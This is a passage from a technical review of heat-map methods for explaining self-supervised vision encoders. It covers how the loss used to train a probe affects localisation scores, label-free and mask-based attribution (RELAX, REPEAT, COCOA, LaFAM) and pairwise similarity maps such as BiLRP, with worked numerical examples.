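The effect can be very large in a real network. Gairola and colleagues report two probes that are equivalent as softmax classifiers, yet one scored 65.7% on the grid pointing game and the other scored 11.9%, barely above chance.

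Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) had already pointed out, in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, that adding the same function of the picture to every logit can change the logits' gradients at will without changing the loss. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) used this fact to alter a classifier so that its Grad-CAM maps for a soccer ball changed radically, while its probabilities and the maps made from them stayed the same.

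Another remedy is to keep the cross-entropy probe and explain a quantity that the shift can't affect, such as the difference between two logits. In the example, the contributions to "class 1 minus class 2" are (2, −1) with either set of weights. But the map then mixes evidence for the dog with evidence against the cat, which is why most researchers explain a single logit.

### What binary cross-entropy changed

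With LRP, the probe trained with binary cross-entropy gave much better localisation on every encoder.

| Encoder | Cross-entropy probe | Binary cross-entropy probe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% | 40 |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% | 18 |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% | 32 |
| Trained with labels | 9% | 32% | 23 |

Gairola and colleagues also tested vision transformers and report that the choice of loss matters for them too. This is expected from the derivation, which concerns only the last layer and assumes nothing about the encoder beneath it.

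The exceptions were Grad-CAM and gradient times input, which did not improve consistently on conventional encoders. For gradient times input, a likely reason is noise from the layers below the probe, which a better probe can do little about. Rao and colleagues found that when such gradient methods explain a whole network down to the pixels, positive attributions are nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it.

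When a linear probe sits on the average of the last convolutional layer, as in a ResNet, Grad-CAM's channel weights are the probe's weights divided by a constant. A shift in the probe's weights therefore directly changes the map. If arbitrary shifts spoiled the cross-entropy maps, Grad-CAM should have benefited as much as LRP. It may have had less room to improve, because it already localises well at the last layer. Still, its smaller improvement is a reason to doubt that the shift accounts for the whole effect.

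Another reason for doubt is that training determines the shift, even though the loss doesn't. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w_k$ is $(p_k-t_k)h$, and because probabilities and targets both sum to one, these gradients sum to zero over the classes. Ordinary gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the class weights. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives this as a conservation law and shows that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, makes the sum shrink exponentially towards zero. With enough weight decay, the weights in the example would end up as (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5) whatever shift they started with. The equivalent probes at 65.7% and 11.9% show that a shift can ruin a map, but ordinary training with small initial weights probably doesn't produce shifts of that size.

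In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) provide a partial check using networks trained with labels. They start from the same shift problem, freeze the original classifier, and train a second head beside it with binary cross-entropy, using that head only to make maps. They measured how often the network both predicted the right class and produced a map whose bright area, when boxed, overlapped the true box well. With Grad-CAM, the second head raised this rate from 37.04% to 44.68% on VGG-16 but lowered it from 41.14% to 40.34% on ResNet-50.

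The details of training mattered a lot. Each picture is a positive example for one class and a negative example for 999, so Oh and Noh gave the positive examples more weight. Without that weighting, the VGG-16 figure was 9.28%. They also set negative channel weights to zero before making the map. When they kept the negative weights, maps from the original class activation method (a simpler relative of Grad-CAM) localised worse with the new head than with the old one, at 39.82% against 47.69% on ResNet-50. Removing the freedom to shift evidently doesn't guarantee a better map by itself. Another drawback is that the map explains a head that had no part in the network's prediction.

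### Probes with more than one layer

A linear probe can only use information that a weighted sum can extract, so Gairola and colleagues also tried probes with several layers. Some of these were conventional, and others used B-cos layers, which earlier work had designed to make networks easier to explain. An ordinary unit computes $w\cdot x$. A B-cos unit keeps its weight vector at length one and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input:

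$$\text{output}=|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\;(w\cdot x)$$

Suppose $B=2$ and the input is (3, 4), which has length 5. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input, so the cosine is 1 and the B-cos unit returns 5. With weights of (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the B-cos unit returns 1.8, whereas an ordinary unit would return 3. The B-cos unit can respond strongly only when its weights line up with the input, so training tends to produce weights that resemble the patterns they detect.

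B-cos layers also have a built-in explanation of their output. For a given input, the cosine is a fixed number, so the layer acts as a weighted sum of its inputs, whose contributions add up exactly to the output. A stack of these layers reduces to a single weighted sum in the same way.

Only the B-cos versions of the multi-layer probes consistently improved the grid scores, so extra capacity alone was not enough and the form of the layers mattered.

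It is harder to tell what such an improvement reveals about the encoder. A forum post titled *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues that the more expressive a probe is, the more its success reflects the probe itself rather than the network under study. Here, a multi-layer probe can weigh the encoder's features differently for every picture, so some of the selectivity in its maps may have come from the labels it was trained on. That is a drawback for studying DINO, though not for building a well-explained dog classifier.

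### Does the probe matter more than the pretraining?

Gairola and colleagues conclude that the training of the classification layer is crucial to explanations, and matters much more than the pretraining scheme. There is good evidence that this training is crucial, but their own numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that it matters much more than pretraining.

The evidence suggests that cross-entropy probes hid most of the difference between the three self-supervised encoders. These encoders are at 48%, 50% and 52% with cross-entropy probes, but range from 66% to 92% with binary cross-entropy probes. Changing the loss adds between 18 and 40 points. Including the encoder trained with labels widens the binary cross-entropy range to 60 points, from 32% to 92%, which is more than changing the loss added for any encoder. The differences between encoders are also visible in the maps.

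Gairola and colleagues make a remark of their own that explains why the encoder has to matter. A linear probe's logit is a weighted sum of the encoder's features, and for many methods its heat map is the same weighted sum of the heat maps for those features:

$$A^{(k)}(p)=\sum_i w_{ki}\,A_i(p)$$

Here $A_i(p)$ is the attribution that feature $i$ gives to pixel $p$. The probe can mix the maps $A_i$ but can't add a pattern that none of them contains.

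Suppose a picture has a dog on the left and a cat on the right, and the encoder's maps for two features have (left, right) values of (4, 1) and (1, 4). Probe weights of (1, 1) give the dog 50% of the attribution, weights of (1, 0) give it 80%, and weights of (1, −0.25) give it all of the positive attribution. The probe therefore determines how well the class map separates the animals, up to a limit set by the encoder. If both features had maps of (2, 2), no weights could separate the dog from the cat.

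In practice, that limit may be loose. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and the grid has only nine cells, so for any one grid, some set of weights could probably put the attribution almost anywhere. But the probe must use the same weights for every picture. DINO's 92% therefore shows that its features allow one fixed set of weights per class to pick out the right cell across many grids. The 52% is less informative about DINO, because the same encoder could score much higher.

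### Better localisation and faithfulness

A map can get a higher grid score, the measure of quality used so far, without becoming a more accurate account of the classifier. Suppose that in a grid of four pictures, the correct cell contributes 5 to the logit and the other three contribute 2 each. The score is 5/11, or 45%. If some feature is equally active in every cell, its weight can be lowered by the same amount for all classes until each cell's contribution has dropped by 2. The contributions are then 3, 0, 0 and 0, which raises the score to 100% but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

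Something similar might explain part of the gain from binary cross-entropy. Each class is absent from nearly all training pictures, so the probe's logits must be low by default. If the probe lowers them partly through negative weights on features that are active almost everywhere, and not just through its bias terms, positive attribution will disappear from most of the grid. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the gain comes from this.

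The removal test is a useful check because lowering every pixel's attribution by the same amount doesn't change the pixels' ranking. On conventional encoders, Gairola and colleagues found a consistent improvement in this test only for LRP, so the evidence for better explanations is much stronger for LRP than for the other methods. For softmax classifiers, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy instead of the change in the logit, which is open to the same arbitrary shift.

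Rao and colleagues raise a more basic problem with the grid. Every cell can influence every logit, so attribution outside the target class's cell may be correct. In one of their grids, two cells show different kinds of dog, and the features of one dog raise the score for the other dog's class. A map that highlights both dogs accurately reflects the network, but it gets a lower score in the grid pointing game.

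They therefore designed a stricter test, DiFull, in which each picture passes through the network separately and has its own classification head. The other pictures can't affect its score, so any attribution to them is certainly wrong. The two tests can give very different results. Gradient times input does poorly on the ordinary grid at the pixel level but is nearly perfect on DiFull. Grad-CAM does well on the ordinary grid when applied at the last layer, but when the same class appears twice in a DiFull grid, it highlights both copies even though only one can affect the score.

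The two probes are also trained for different tasks. A softmax probe is trained to pick the class that fits best, while a probe trained with binary cross-entropy predicts separately whether each class is present. In a grid of nine objects, only the second task has a clear answer for every cell, so it isn't surprising that the binary cross-entropy probe's maps separate the objects better. Those maps don't necessarily give a better explanation of a softmax classifier that is in use.

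### Comparing pretraining methods by their heat maps

Heat maps for "dog" from two encoders are comparable only if the probes were trained with the same loss, weight decay and starting weights. DINO localises far better than CLIP when both probes use cross-entropy or both use binary cross-entropy, but DINO with a cross-entropy probe (52%) scores about the same as CLIP with a binary cross-entropy probe (51%). The same caution applies to the labelled classifiers that Gur and colleagues attached to RotNet's layers.

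The probe's training recipe affects how large the differences between encoders look, even when every encoder gets the same one. Someone who tried only cross-entropy probes could reasonably have concluded that DINO, MoCo v2 and BYOL produce equally good maps. It is better to train several kinds of probe on each encoder and check whether the result holds for all of them. In the LRP results, the order of the five encoders is the same with both losses, so the order is more trustworthy than the size of any gap.

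An earlier comparison shows how easy it is to conclude more about pretraining than the maps support. In *A Study of the Generalizability of Self-Supervised Representations*, Tendle and Hasan (2021) used wildlife photographs from camera traps to compare two ResNet-50 networks, one pretrained with Barlow Twins and the other with labels. They made the maps with Score-CAM, which weights each channel by the class score the network gives when only the region that activates the channel remains visible. The Barlow Twins network's maps were more concentrated on the animals, and they took this "sharp focus" as evidence of better invariance.

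Tendle and Hasan looked at four pictures for each of six conditions, such as unusual lighting or an off-centre animal. They had also fully fine-tuned both networks on labelled wildlife pictures, so the maps reflect a new classifier and a modified encoder as well as the original pretraining. When they measured invariance more directly, by shifting, rotating, flipping and zooming whole pictures and recording the networks' confidence, the two networks behaved similarly.

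## How can a representation be explained when there is no class to explain?

Some methods don't need a probe because they compute a number directly from the representation and explain that number. The number is usually a similarity, and the methods differ mainly in whether they compare the image with itself, with partly hidden copies of itself, or with other images the researcher picks.

### Comparing an image with itself

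Heat-map methods can explain any single coordinate of a representation. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) combines the maps for all the coordinates, weighting each map by the coordinate's value for the image so that strongly active coordinates count for more.

With 2,048 coordinates, making every map separately would be slow. But many heat-map methods are linear: their maps add up in the same way as the outputs, as they did for linear probes. For these methods, one map is enough. It explains the inner product

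$$g_x(\tilde x)=\langle f(x),f(\tilde x)\rangle=\sum_j f_j(x)\,f_j(\tilde x)$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $x$ is the image and $\tilde x$ is a varied copy of it. The representation $f(x)$ stays fixed while the method varies $\tilde x$. The label-free importance of pixel $i$ is then $b_i=a_i(g_x,x)$, where $a_i$ is the score from any linear heat-map method.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the encoder computes $f(x)=(x_1+x_2,\;x_2)$. For $x=(1,2)$ the representation is (3, 2), so the number to explain is $3(\tilde x_1+\tilde x_2)+2\tilde x_2=3\tilde x_1+5\tilde x_2$. Gradient times input assigns contributions of 3 and 10 to the two pixels. These add up to 13, the squared length of the representation ($3^2+2^2$).

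This is an instance of a general result. A heat-map method is complete if its scores add up to the output it explains, minus a constant baseline. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that a linear and complete method gives label-free scores with

$$\sum_i b_i=\|f(x)\|^2-b_0$$

where $b_0$ is a constant. One such method is Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline picture, such as a black one, to the real picture. The inner product also has the advantage that rotating the representation space leaves it unchanged, so the map doesn't depend on which axes the network happened to use. However, completeness only guarantees that the scores account for the squared length. It doesn't make the squared length an interesting thing to explain.

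Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on three encoders, including a SimCLR network trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with baseline values and measured how far the representation moved. It moved much further than when they replaced random pixels, and Integrated Gradients did best on all three encoders. The maps therefore find pixels that influence the representation, but the test can't show which information those pixels supply because it measures only the distance moved, not the direction.

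Adding up the coordinates' maps could hide useful information if each coordinate had a clear meaning. To check this, the researchers trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct pictures, with a penalty that encourages each coordinate to track a separate factor such as position or size. A stronger penalty did not reliably make the coordinates' maps more distinct. As the penalty grew, the correlation between the maps fell slightly on handwritten digits (a rank correlation of −0.15) and rose on simple shapes (0.43). The researchers suggest that this is because a network can infer both the position and the size of a shape from its edges. A heat map cannot separate information that comes from the same pixels. They conclude that the weighted sum loses no interpretable information. That seems fair for these networks, which had three or six coordinates, but less certain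 for an encoder with thousands.

The same paper also ranks training images by their importance to a representation, as does *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025), but these rankings concern training data rather than pixels.

### Hiding parts of the image at random

RELAX, from Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2023), in *RELAX*, compares an image with partly hidden copies of itself. It adapts RISE, an earlier method that does the same for class scores. Each mask begins as a 7-by-7 grid of random zeros and ones, which the software enlarges smoothly and crops to the size of the picture. A pixel's mask value $M_{ij}$ is then 0 if the mask hides it, 1 if it is fully visible, and in between near the edges of a hidden patch. With $h$ for the representation of the whole picture, $\bar h_n$ for the representation under mask $n$, and $s$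 for cosine similarity, the importance of a pixel is

$$R_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_M\big[s(h,\bar h)\,M_{ij}\big]\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}s(h,\bar h_n)\,M_{ij}(n)$$

Suppose a picture shows a dog in front of a wall, and there are four equally likely masks. The similarity to the original is 1 with both visible, 0.9 with only the dog, 0.3 with only the wall, and 0.2 with neither. The dog's importance is (1 + 0.9)/4, or 0.475, and the wall's is (1 + 0.3)/4, or 0.325. The wall gets a high score despite contributing little, because one of the two masks that show it also shows the dog. RELAX scores have no natural zero, so only differences within a map are informative.

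Those differences can be small. In one picture that Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024), in *REPEAT*, use as an example, all the RELAX scores lie between about 0.79 and 0.81. This makes the precision of the estimate important. The RELAX paper proves that the error at a given pixel is below $t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N\geq\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks and state that this ensures an error below 0.01 with 99% probability. However, their formula gives an error bound of $t=\sqrt{5.30/6000}$, or about 0.03, and a bound of 0.01 would need about 26,500 masks. Both the 2021 preprint and the journal article give the figure of 0.01. The formula also assumes that the similarity lies between 0 and 1. This holds for a ResNet, whose outputs are never negative, but a vision transformer's similarities can be negative, which doubles the error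 bound.

An error bound of 0.03 would be too loose to rank any of the pixels in that example. But Wickstrøm and colleagues measured the error on ten pictures and found it far below the bound, and their localisation scores changed by less than one point between repeated runs. So the maps are probably stable enough, though the theorem doesn't prove it.

The main experiment compared three ResNet-50 encoders: one trained with labels, one with SimCLR, and one with SwAV, which trains by matching views of a picture to a set of learned prototypes. It measured how often the brightest point of the map fell on an object in 1,000 pictures from VOC, a collection with boxes around the objects.

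| Encoder | RELAX | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 85.2% | 75.9% |
| SwAV | 84.7% | 76.3% |
| Trained with labels | 86.6% | 82.8% |

The gradient map averages the gradients of all the coordinates, so it explains the average coordinate, while RELAX uses masks to explain a similarity. Some of RELAX's advantage may therefore come from the quantity it explains rather than from the masks.

The test also merges all the objects in a picture into one region, so a map gets a full score if it highlights any of them. Wickstrøm and colleagues therefore looked at individual pictures to see how the encoders treat several objects. In a picture of a bird with a less conspicuous bird behind it, the maps for SwAV and the labelled network highlighted both birds, while the map for SimCLR put little emphasis on the second. For a picture of three elephants, they conclude that SimCLR "uses little or no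 information about the third elephant".

The map doesn't fully support that conclusion, because small coordinates barely affect cosine similarity. Suppose the representation is (10, 1), and only the second coordinate responds to the third elephant. Hiding that elephant changes the representation to (10, 0), but the similarity is still 0.995. A probe could nevertheless detect the elephant perfectly from the second coordinate. The squared length has the same problem, since this coordinate contributes only 1 of its 101 units. Both methods give the most weight to large coordinates, which are not necessarily the most informative.

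When the map highlights two birds, it can't show whether the encoder represents two birds or just has one feather-detecting feature that responds in two places.

RELAX is slow because every mask requires a run of the encoder. *Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a second network to produce a mask in a single pass. This network learns to show as little of the picture as possible while keeping the representation close to the original. In one picture of several animals, the mask for DINO showed every animal in full, the mask for a network trained with labels showed an ear and face region, and the masks for SimCLR and SwAV included some background. NEM-U may leave out a second bird if the first is enough to preserve the representation. The masking network also learns from thousands of pictures, which may account for some of the neatness of its outlines.

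### What does the uncertainty map measure?

RELAX comes with a second map, which is supposed to show how uncertain each importance score is:

$$U_{ij}\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(s(h,\bar h_n)-\bar R_{ij}\big)^2M_{ij}(n)$$

where $\bar R_{ij}$ is the estimated importance. As written, the two formulas don't fit together. If the similarity were 0.8 under every mask and a pixel were visible half the time, its importance would be 0.4 and its uncertainty 0.08, even though nothing varied. The algorithm that Wickstrøm and colleagues ran avoids this by dividing by the pixel's total mask value instead of by $N$. The importance is then 0.8 and the uncertainty is zero.

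With this correction, the dog in the earlier example has an importance of 0.95 and the wall 0.65. The similarities are 1 and 0.9 when the dog is visible, which gives a variance of 0.0025. They are 1 and 0.3 when the wall is visible, which gives a variance of 0.1225. The wall's "uncertainty" is about fifty times the dog's, but only because the similarity also depends on whether the dog is visible. Using more masks wouldn't reduce the wall's uncertainty. In the published pictures, the main object usually has the lowest uncertainty, which fits this explanation.

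Wickstrøm and colleagues also tried deleting every pixel whose uncertainty was above the picture's median. They scored the resulting map on how well it tracked the effect of pixels on a classifier's confidence. The score rose from 20.2 to 22.9 for SimCLR but fell from 21.3 to 18.3 for SwAV. The classifier was an AlexNet, though, so the score reflects which pixels matter to a different network from the one being explained.

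REPEAT replaces this estimate with one that addresses a more useful question, which is whether a pixel is reliably among the important ones. It runs RELAX ten times with fresh masks. In each run, it counts a pixel as important if its score is above the map's average. If $p$ is the share of runs in which the pixel passes, the uncertainty is

$$U=p(1-p)$$

If the method only counted passes, a pixel that passed in five runs out of ten would have the maximum uncertainty of 0.25, and one that always passed would have none. But the method also multiplies each pass by the pixel's score as a fraction of the highest score in the map. A pixel that passes every time with 98% of the highest score therefore has $p=0.98$ and a small uncertainty of about 0.02, even though there is no doubt about whether it passes.

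Wickstrøm and colleagues tested the new estimate with a version of the randomisation test that checks whether the uncertainty map becomes more disordered, as it should. Any positive score is a pass. REPEAT scored 0.48 on a ResNet-50 and 0.13 on a vision transformer, while RELAX scored −0.08 and −0.07. Both encoders were trained with labels, so the result may not hold for self-supervised ones.

They also tested whether unfamiliar pictures produce higher uncertainty. With a ResNet-50, REPEAT and RELAX both separated unfamiliar satellite images perfectly from ordinary photographs, but RELAX wrongly gave the satellite images lower uncertainty. REPEAT also gave the unfamiliar pictures lower uncertainty when they were small pictures of clothing and the model was a vision transformer.

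The uncertainty REPEAT finds depends on the number of masks. With enough masks, the ten runs would agree on nearly every pixel and the uncertainty would almost vanish. The method uses only about 1,000 masks per run, partly to make the runs differ more. This uncertainty is a useful measure of how noisy the masking is, but neither method estimates how much the map would change if someone pretrained the encoder again.

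### Comparing an image with chosen pictures

Similarity to itself is an odd thing to explain about a picture, and people more often want to know why an encoder places it near some other pictures. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, let the researcher choose those pictures. Their method, COCOA, uses a set $C$ of pictures of interest, the corpus, and a contrasting set $F$, the foil. It explains

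$$\gamma(\tilde x)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}s(\tilde x,c)-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v\in F}s(\tilde x,v)$$

where $s$ is again the cosine similarity of two representations. Any of the usual heat-map methods can then explain this number. If every representation is scaled to length one, the formula is the inner product of the picture's representation with a single direction: the average of the corpus minus the average of the foil.

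In the main experiment, the corpus was 100 pictures of one class and the foil was 1,500 random training pictures. Lin and colleagues ran the removal test in both directions, tracking the probability that a probe gave to the corpus class. A good map should get a high insertion score when its top-ranked pixels are added to a blurred picture first, and a low deletion score when those pixels are removed first. The table shows results for heat maps made with random masks. The first pair of columns covers SimCLR on ImageNet, with pictures from the same class as the corpus. The second pair covers SimSiam, another method that matches views, on CIFAR-10, with pictures from other classes.

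| Number explained | Same class: insertion | Same class: deletion | Other class: insertion | Other class: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to itself (RELAX) | 0.396 | 0.160 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| Similarity to itself, minus foil | 0.424 | 0.141 | 0.040 | 0.081 |
| Similarity to corpus | 0.394 | 0.166 | 0.086 | 0.043 |
| Similarity to corpus, minus foil (COCOA) | 0.456 | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.031 |
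| Random ranking of pixels | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

When the picture comes from another class, RELAX does worse than a random ranking. This is expected because the pixels that make a dog picture similar to itself are mostly dog pixels, and adding those first makes the probe less likely to predict "cat". COCOA can identify whatever makes the dog resemble a cat, but the two targets based on self-similarity can't. The ImageNet results for other classes are consistent with this, but the best average insertion score there was below 0.002, so there was very little resemblance for the maps to show.

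For pictures of the same class, the foil matters more than the corpus. Replacing the picture itself with a corpus did not help until Lin and colleagues also subtracted the similarity to a foil of random pictures. A likely reason is that a ResNet's outputs are never negative, so any two pictures are somewhat similar. The subtraction removes much of what all pictures share. It requires no human categories and can also be used with self-similarity.

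The same experiments also compare random masks with gradients as ways of explaining cosine self-similarity. For SimCLR, the insertion score was 0.396 with random masks, 0.362 with Integrated Gradients and 0.409 with GradientSHAP, a related method that averages over several baselines. For SimSiam, on pictures of the corpus class, random masks did clearly better on insertion (0.630 against 0.403 and 0.500) but worse on deletion. So RELAX's lead over the gradient maps in its own tests was probably not due to the masks alone.

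A corpus of dogs brings back the human category that the method was meant to do without, because someone has to decide which pictures count as dogs. This is less visible than with a probe, since nothing is trained. The pictures also have more in common than dogs. Suppose a representation has one coordinate for dogs and one for grass, and the corpus mostly shows dogs on lawns, with an average of (0.8, 0.5). If the foil is random pictures with an average of (0.1, 0.1), COCOA explains the direction (0.7, 0.4), and a patch of grass counts as evidence for "dog". If the foil is empty lawns with an average of (0.1, 0.6), the direction is (0.7, −0.1), and the same grass counts slightly against "dog", even though the encoder and the picture haven't changed. A researcher who sees the grass highlighted might blame the encoder for a shortcut that comes from the choice of foil.

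In one experiment on SimCLR, Lin and colleagues avoided a class-based corpus by using a single picture as the corpus and explaining altered copies of it. For a photograph of a springer spaniel, the maps highlighted the dog's face after flipping, cropping and colour changes. When they rotated the picture by 90 degrees, a change not included in SimCLR's training, the probe classified the dog as a llama and the map highlighted its body. They call the face the "class-preserving" region, but the map explains similarity to the original photograph, while the class comes from the probe. The map and the class changed together in this picture, which suggests a link, but Lin and colleagues show only a few photographs and don't test whether hiding the face changes the class.

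With CLIP, the corpus can be a caption. In a picture with a bicycle and a car, a caption naming one of them moved the highlighted region to that object, while the map for self-similarity was spread over the scene. COCOA can therefore separate several objects in one image, but only if someone names them. Lin and colleagues also point out that the method can't explain a corpus that the encoder has learned nothing about. It would still produce a map, so it makes sense to check first, for example with a probe, that the encoder can tell the corpus from the foil.

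### Averaging the activations

The simplest option is not to choose a number at all. Karjauv and Albayrak (2024), in *LaFAM*, take the channels $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and average them at each location:

$$\bar A_{ij}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}A^k_{ij}$$

They rescale the result to run from 0 to 1 and stretch it over the picture. The method needs only one run of the encoder and is close to what Gidaris and colleagues did with RotNet's activations.

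In the earlier Grad-CAM example with two channels, the four locations have averages of 2, 2.5, 1 and 6, which rescale to 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 1. The map is brightest at the bottom right, where the second channel is strong. It is the same whether someone is interested in the dog or the cat. The bottom left gets zero despite being active, because the rescaling always sets the weakest location to zero.

LaFAM implicitly explains the average of the representation's coordinates. A ResNet averages each channel over all locations to get its representation, so the unscaled map shows how much each location contributes to that average coordinate. Label-free feature importance at the same layer would instead weight each channel by its own coordinate. Weighting all channels equally is also a choice, and it favours channels with large values.

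Karjauv and Albayrak compared LaFAM with RELAX, which they ran with 2,048 masks. On VOC pictures, LaFAM's brightest point fell on the object 94.7% of the time for SimCLR and 93.6% for SwAV, against 91.6% and 82.7% for RELAX. LaFAM also did better on the other five measures, and on ImageNet pictures. This is a strong result for such a simple method, but it is puzzling because Wickstrøm and colleagues had tested a label-free version of Grad-CAM which, as they describe it, also weights all channels equally, and it found an object in only 57.0% of VOC pictures for SimCLR. The two studies used different selections of pictures, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap, so some detail of the implementation probably differs.

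Karjauv and Albayrak present LaFAM as especially useful for scenes with several objects, since it can highlight all of them at once. Their measurements don't test this, because they left out pictures with more than one class, so the claim rests on a few examples. They also show pictures that a network trained with labels misclassified, in which LaFAM highlighted the correct object and Grad-CAM highlighted something else. Grad-CAM may still have been right, because it was explaining the class that the network wrongly predicted, and what it highlighted may well have caused the mistake.

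A map can also score well on localisation without accounting for the representation. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found this in *HiLRP* when they extended relevance propagation to newer kinds of vision transformer. In five of these networks, existing rules let the total relevance collapse to zero or grow several times too large on its way back to the image. The maps still localised objects well, since a map can sum to zero and still be brightest on the object. Their method, HiLRP, divides each network into four types of operation and gives each type a rule that conserves relevance. It can start from a similarity as well as from a class score, so it offers self-supervised transformers something close to the completeness that Crabbé and van der Schaar proved for label-free importance.

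## How can the comparison of two images in contrastive training be visualised?

The correct answer in SimCLR's pretext task depends on two images. For example, one view might show a dog with a red ball. If its partner is a crop containing only the ball, the two views match because of the ball, and a map of the first view should highlight it. If the partner is a crop of the dog's head, the map should highlight the head, even though the first view is the same. A map that explains an image's similarity to itself, such as one from RELAX, can't change in this way because it doesn't use the partner.

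An alternative is to explain the pair's similarity score. COCOA nearly does this when its corpus is a single image, but it produces a map for only one of the two images. Other methods map both, and some also show which parts of the two images match each other.

### Dividing the score among locations

Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, found a simple way to do this for networks that average their last convolutional layer. Let $a_p$ be the vector of channel activations at location $p$ of the first image, $h$ the average of these vectors over all $N$ locations, and $h'$ the partner's representation. Because $h$ is an average, the cosine similarity splits into one term per location:

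$$s(h,h')=\frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}=\sum_p\frac{a_p\cdot h'}{N\,\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

The terms add up to the similarity exactly. Swapping the roles of the two images gives the partner's map.

Take an image with two locations, whose activations are (4, 0) on the left and (0, 2) on the right. Its representation is (2, 1), and its map depends on the partner:

| Partner's representation | Left | Right | Similarity |
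|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| (2, 1), the image itself | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |

Some networks keep each channel's maximum instead of its average. For these, the method credits the location that produced the maximum.

The map includes every channel, whereas earlier visualisations showed only the ten largest contributions. This matters because similarity is usually spread over many channels. Stylianou and colleagues found that, in a face-recognition network with 512 coordinates, the ten largest contributions made up less than 30% of the similarity, on average over 1,000 pairs from the same class.

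Their networks learned from labelled landmarks, faces and hotel rooms, but the formula also works for a SimCLR or Barlow Twins encoder with a ResNet architecture. However, it applies only up to the encoder's output. The projection head has nonlinear layers, so a similarity measured after it no longer splits neatly into one term per location.

### Which part matches which?

Separate maps for the two images don't show which parts of one image were matched to which parts of the other. Suppose both images show a dog and a ball, and their similarity of 10 comes equally from matching dog to dog and ball to ball. Each map then assigns 5 to the dog and 5 to the ball. Both maps would look the same if the network had instead matched each dog to the other image's ball.

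Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, therefore assign relevance to pairs of pixels. Their method, BiLRP, starts from the inner product of the two representations and passes it back layer by layer, as LRP does. The difference is that each share of relevance belongs to a pair of units, $k$ in the first image's run through the network and $k'$ in the second's:

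$$R_{jj'}=\sum_{k,k'}\frac{x_j\,x'_{j'}\,\rho(w_{jk})\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{i,i'}x_i\,x'_{i'}\,\rho(w_{ik})\,\rho(w_{i'k'})}\,R_{kk'},\qquad \rho(w)=w+\gamma w^{+}$$

Here $x_j$ and $x'_{j'}$ are activations for the two images, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $\gamma$ is a constant that increases the influence of positive weights. A pair of units receives relevance only if both are active and they feed a relevant pair in the layer above.

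Two pictures of 128 by 128 pixels have about 268 million pixel pairs, so applying this rule directly would be hopeless. But the fraction separates into one factor for each image, and the whole calculation reduces to ordinary LRP. The method runs LRP on every coordinate $f_m$ of the representation, once for each image, and multiplies the results:

$$R_{ii'}=\sum_m \mathrm{LRP}_i(f_m,x)\;\mathrm{LRP}_{i'}(f_m,x')$$

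The two-pixel encoder from the previous section, $f(x)=(x_1+x_2,\;x_2)$, makes a small example. The image (1, 2) has the representation (3, 2), and a partner (2, 1) has (3, 1), so the inner product is 11. The image's pixels contribute 1 and 2 to the first coordinate and 0 and 2 to the second. The partner's contribute 2 and 1, then 0 and 1. Multiplying and adding gives:

| | Partner's pixel 1 | Partner's pixel 2 | Total |
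|---|---|---|---|
| Image's pixel 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Image's pixel 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The totals are the two single-image maps, which lose the information in the four inner cells. BiLRP usually displays the scores in these cells as lines connecting the two pictures. Eberle and colleagues prove that the scores add up to the inner product in ReLU networks without bias terms.

This still takes considerable computation, since an encoder with 2,048 coordinates needs 4,096 runs of LRP for one pair of images. Eberle and colleagues reduced the number of runs to 200 by randomly projecting the features of a VGG-16 onto 100 dimensions, which approximately preserves inner products. They also merged the pixels into 8-by-8 blocks for display.

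They tested BiLRP on a small network they had trained to count matching digits in two sequences of six, so they knew which pairs of digits should be connected. BiLRP recovered these connections better than three simpler methods. On photographs, VGG-16, which was trained with labels, matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. In a pair where both pictures showed a large animal, the similarity came from a small white calf at the side. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) later used BiLRP to look for shortcuts in SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP.

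Several newer methods also score pairs. One of them, Integrated Jacobians, has the same product form as BiLRP but builds the two factors by integrating derivatives over a series of interpolated inputs, as *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) explains. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies Integrated Jacobians to CLIP to score each pairing of a caption word with an image patch.

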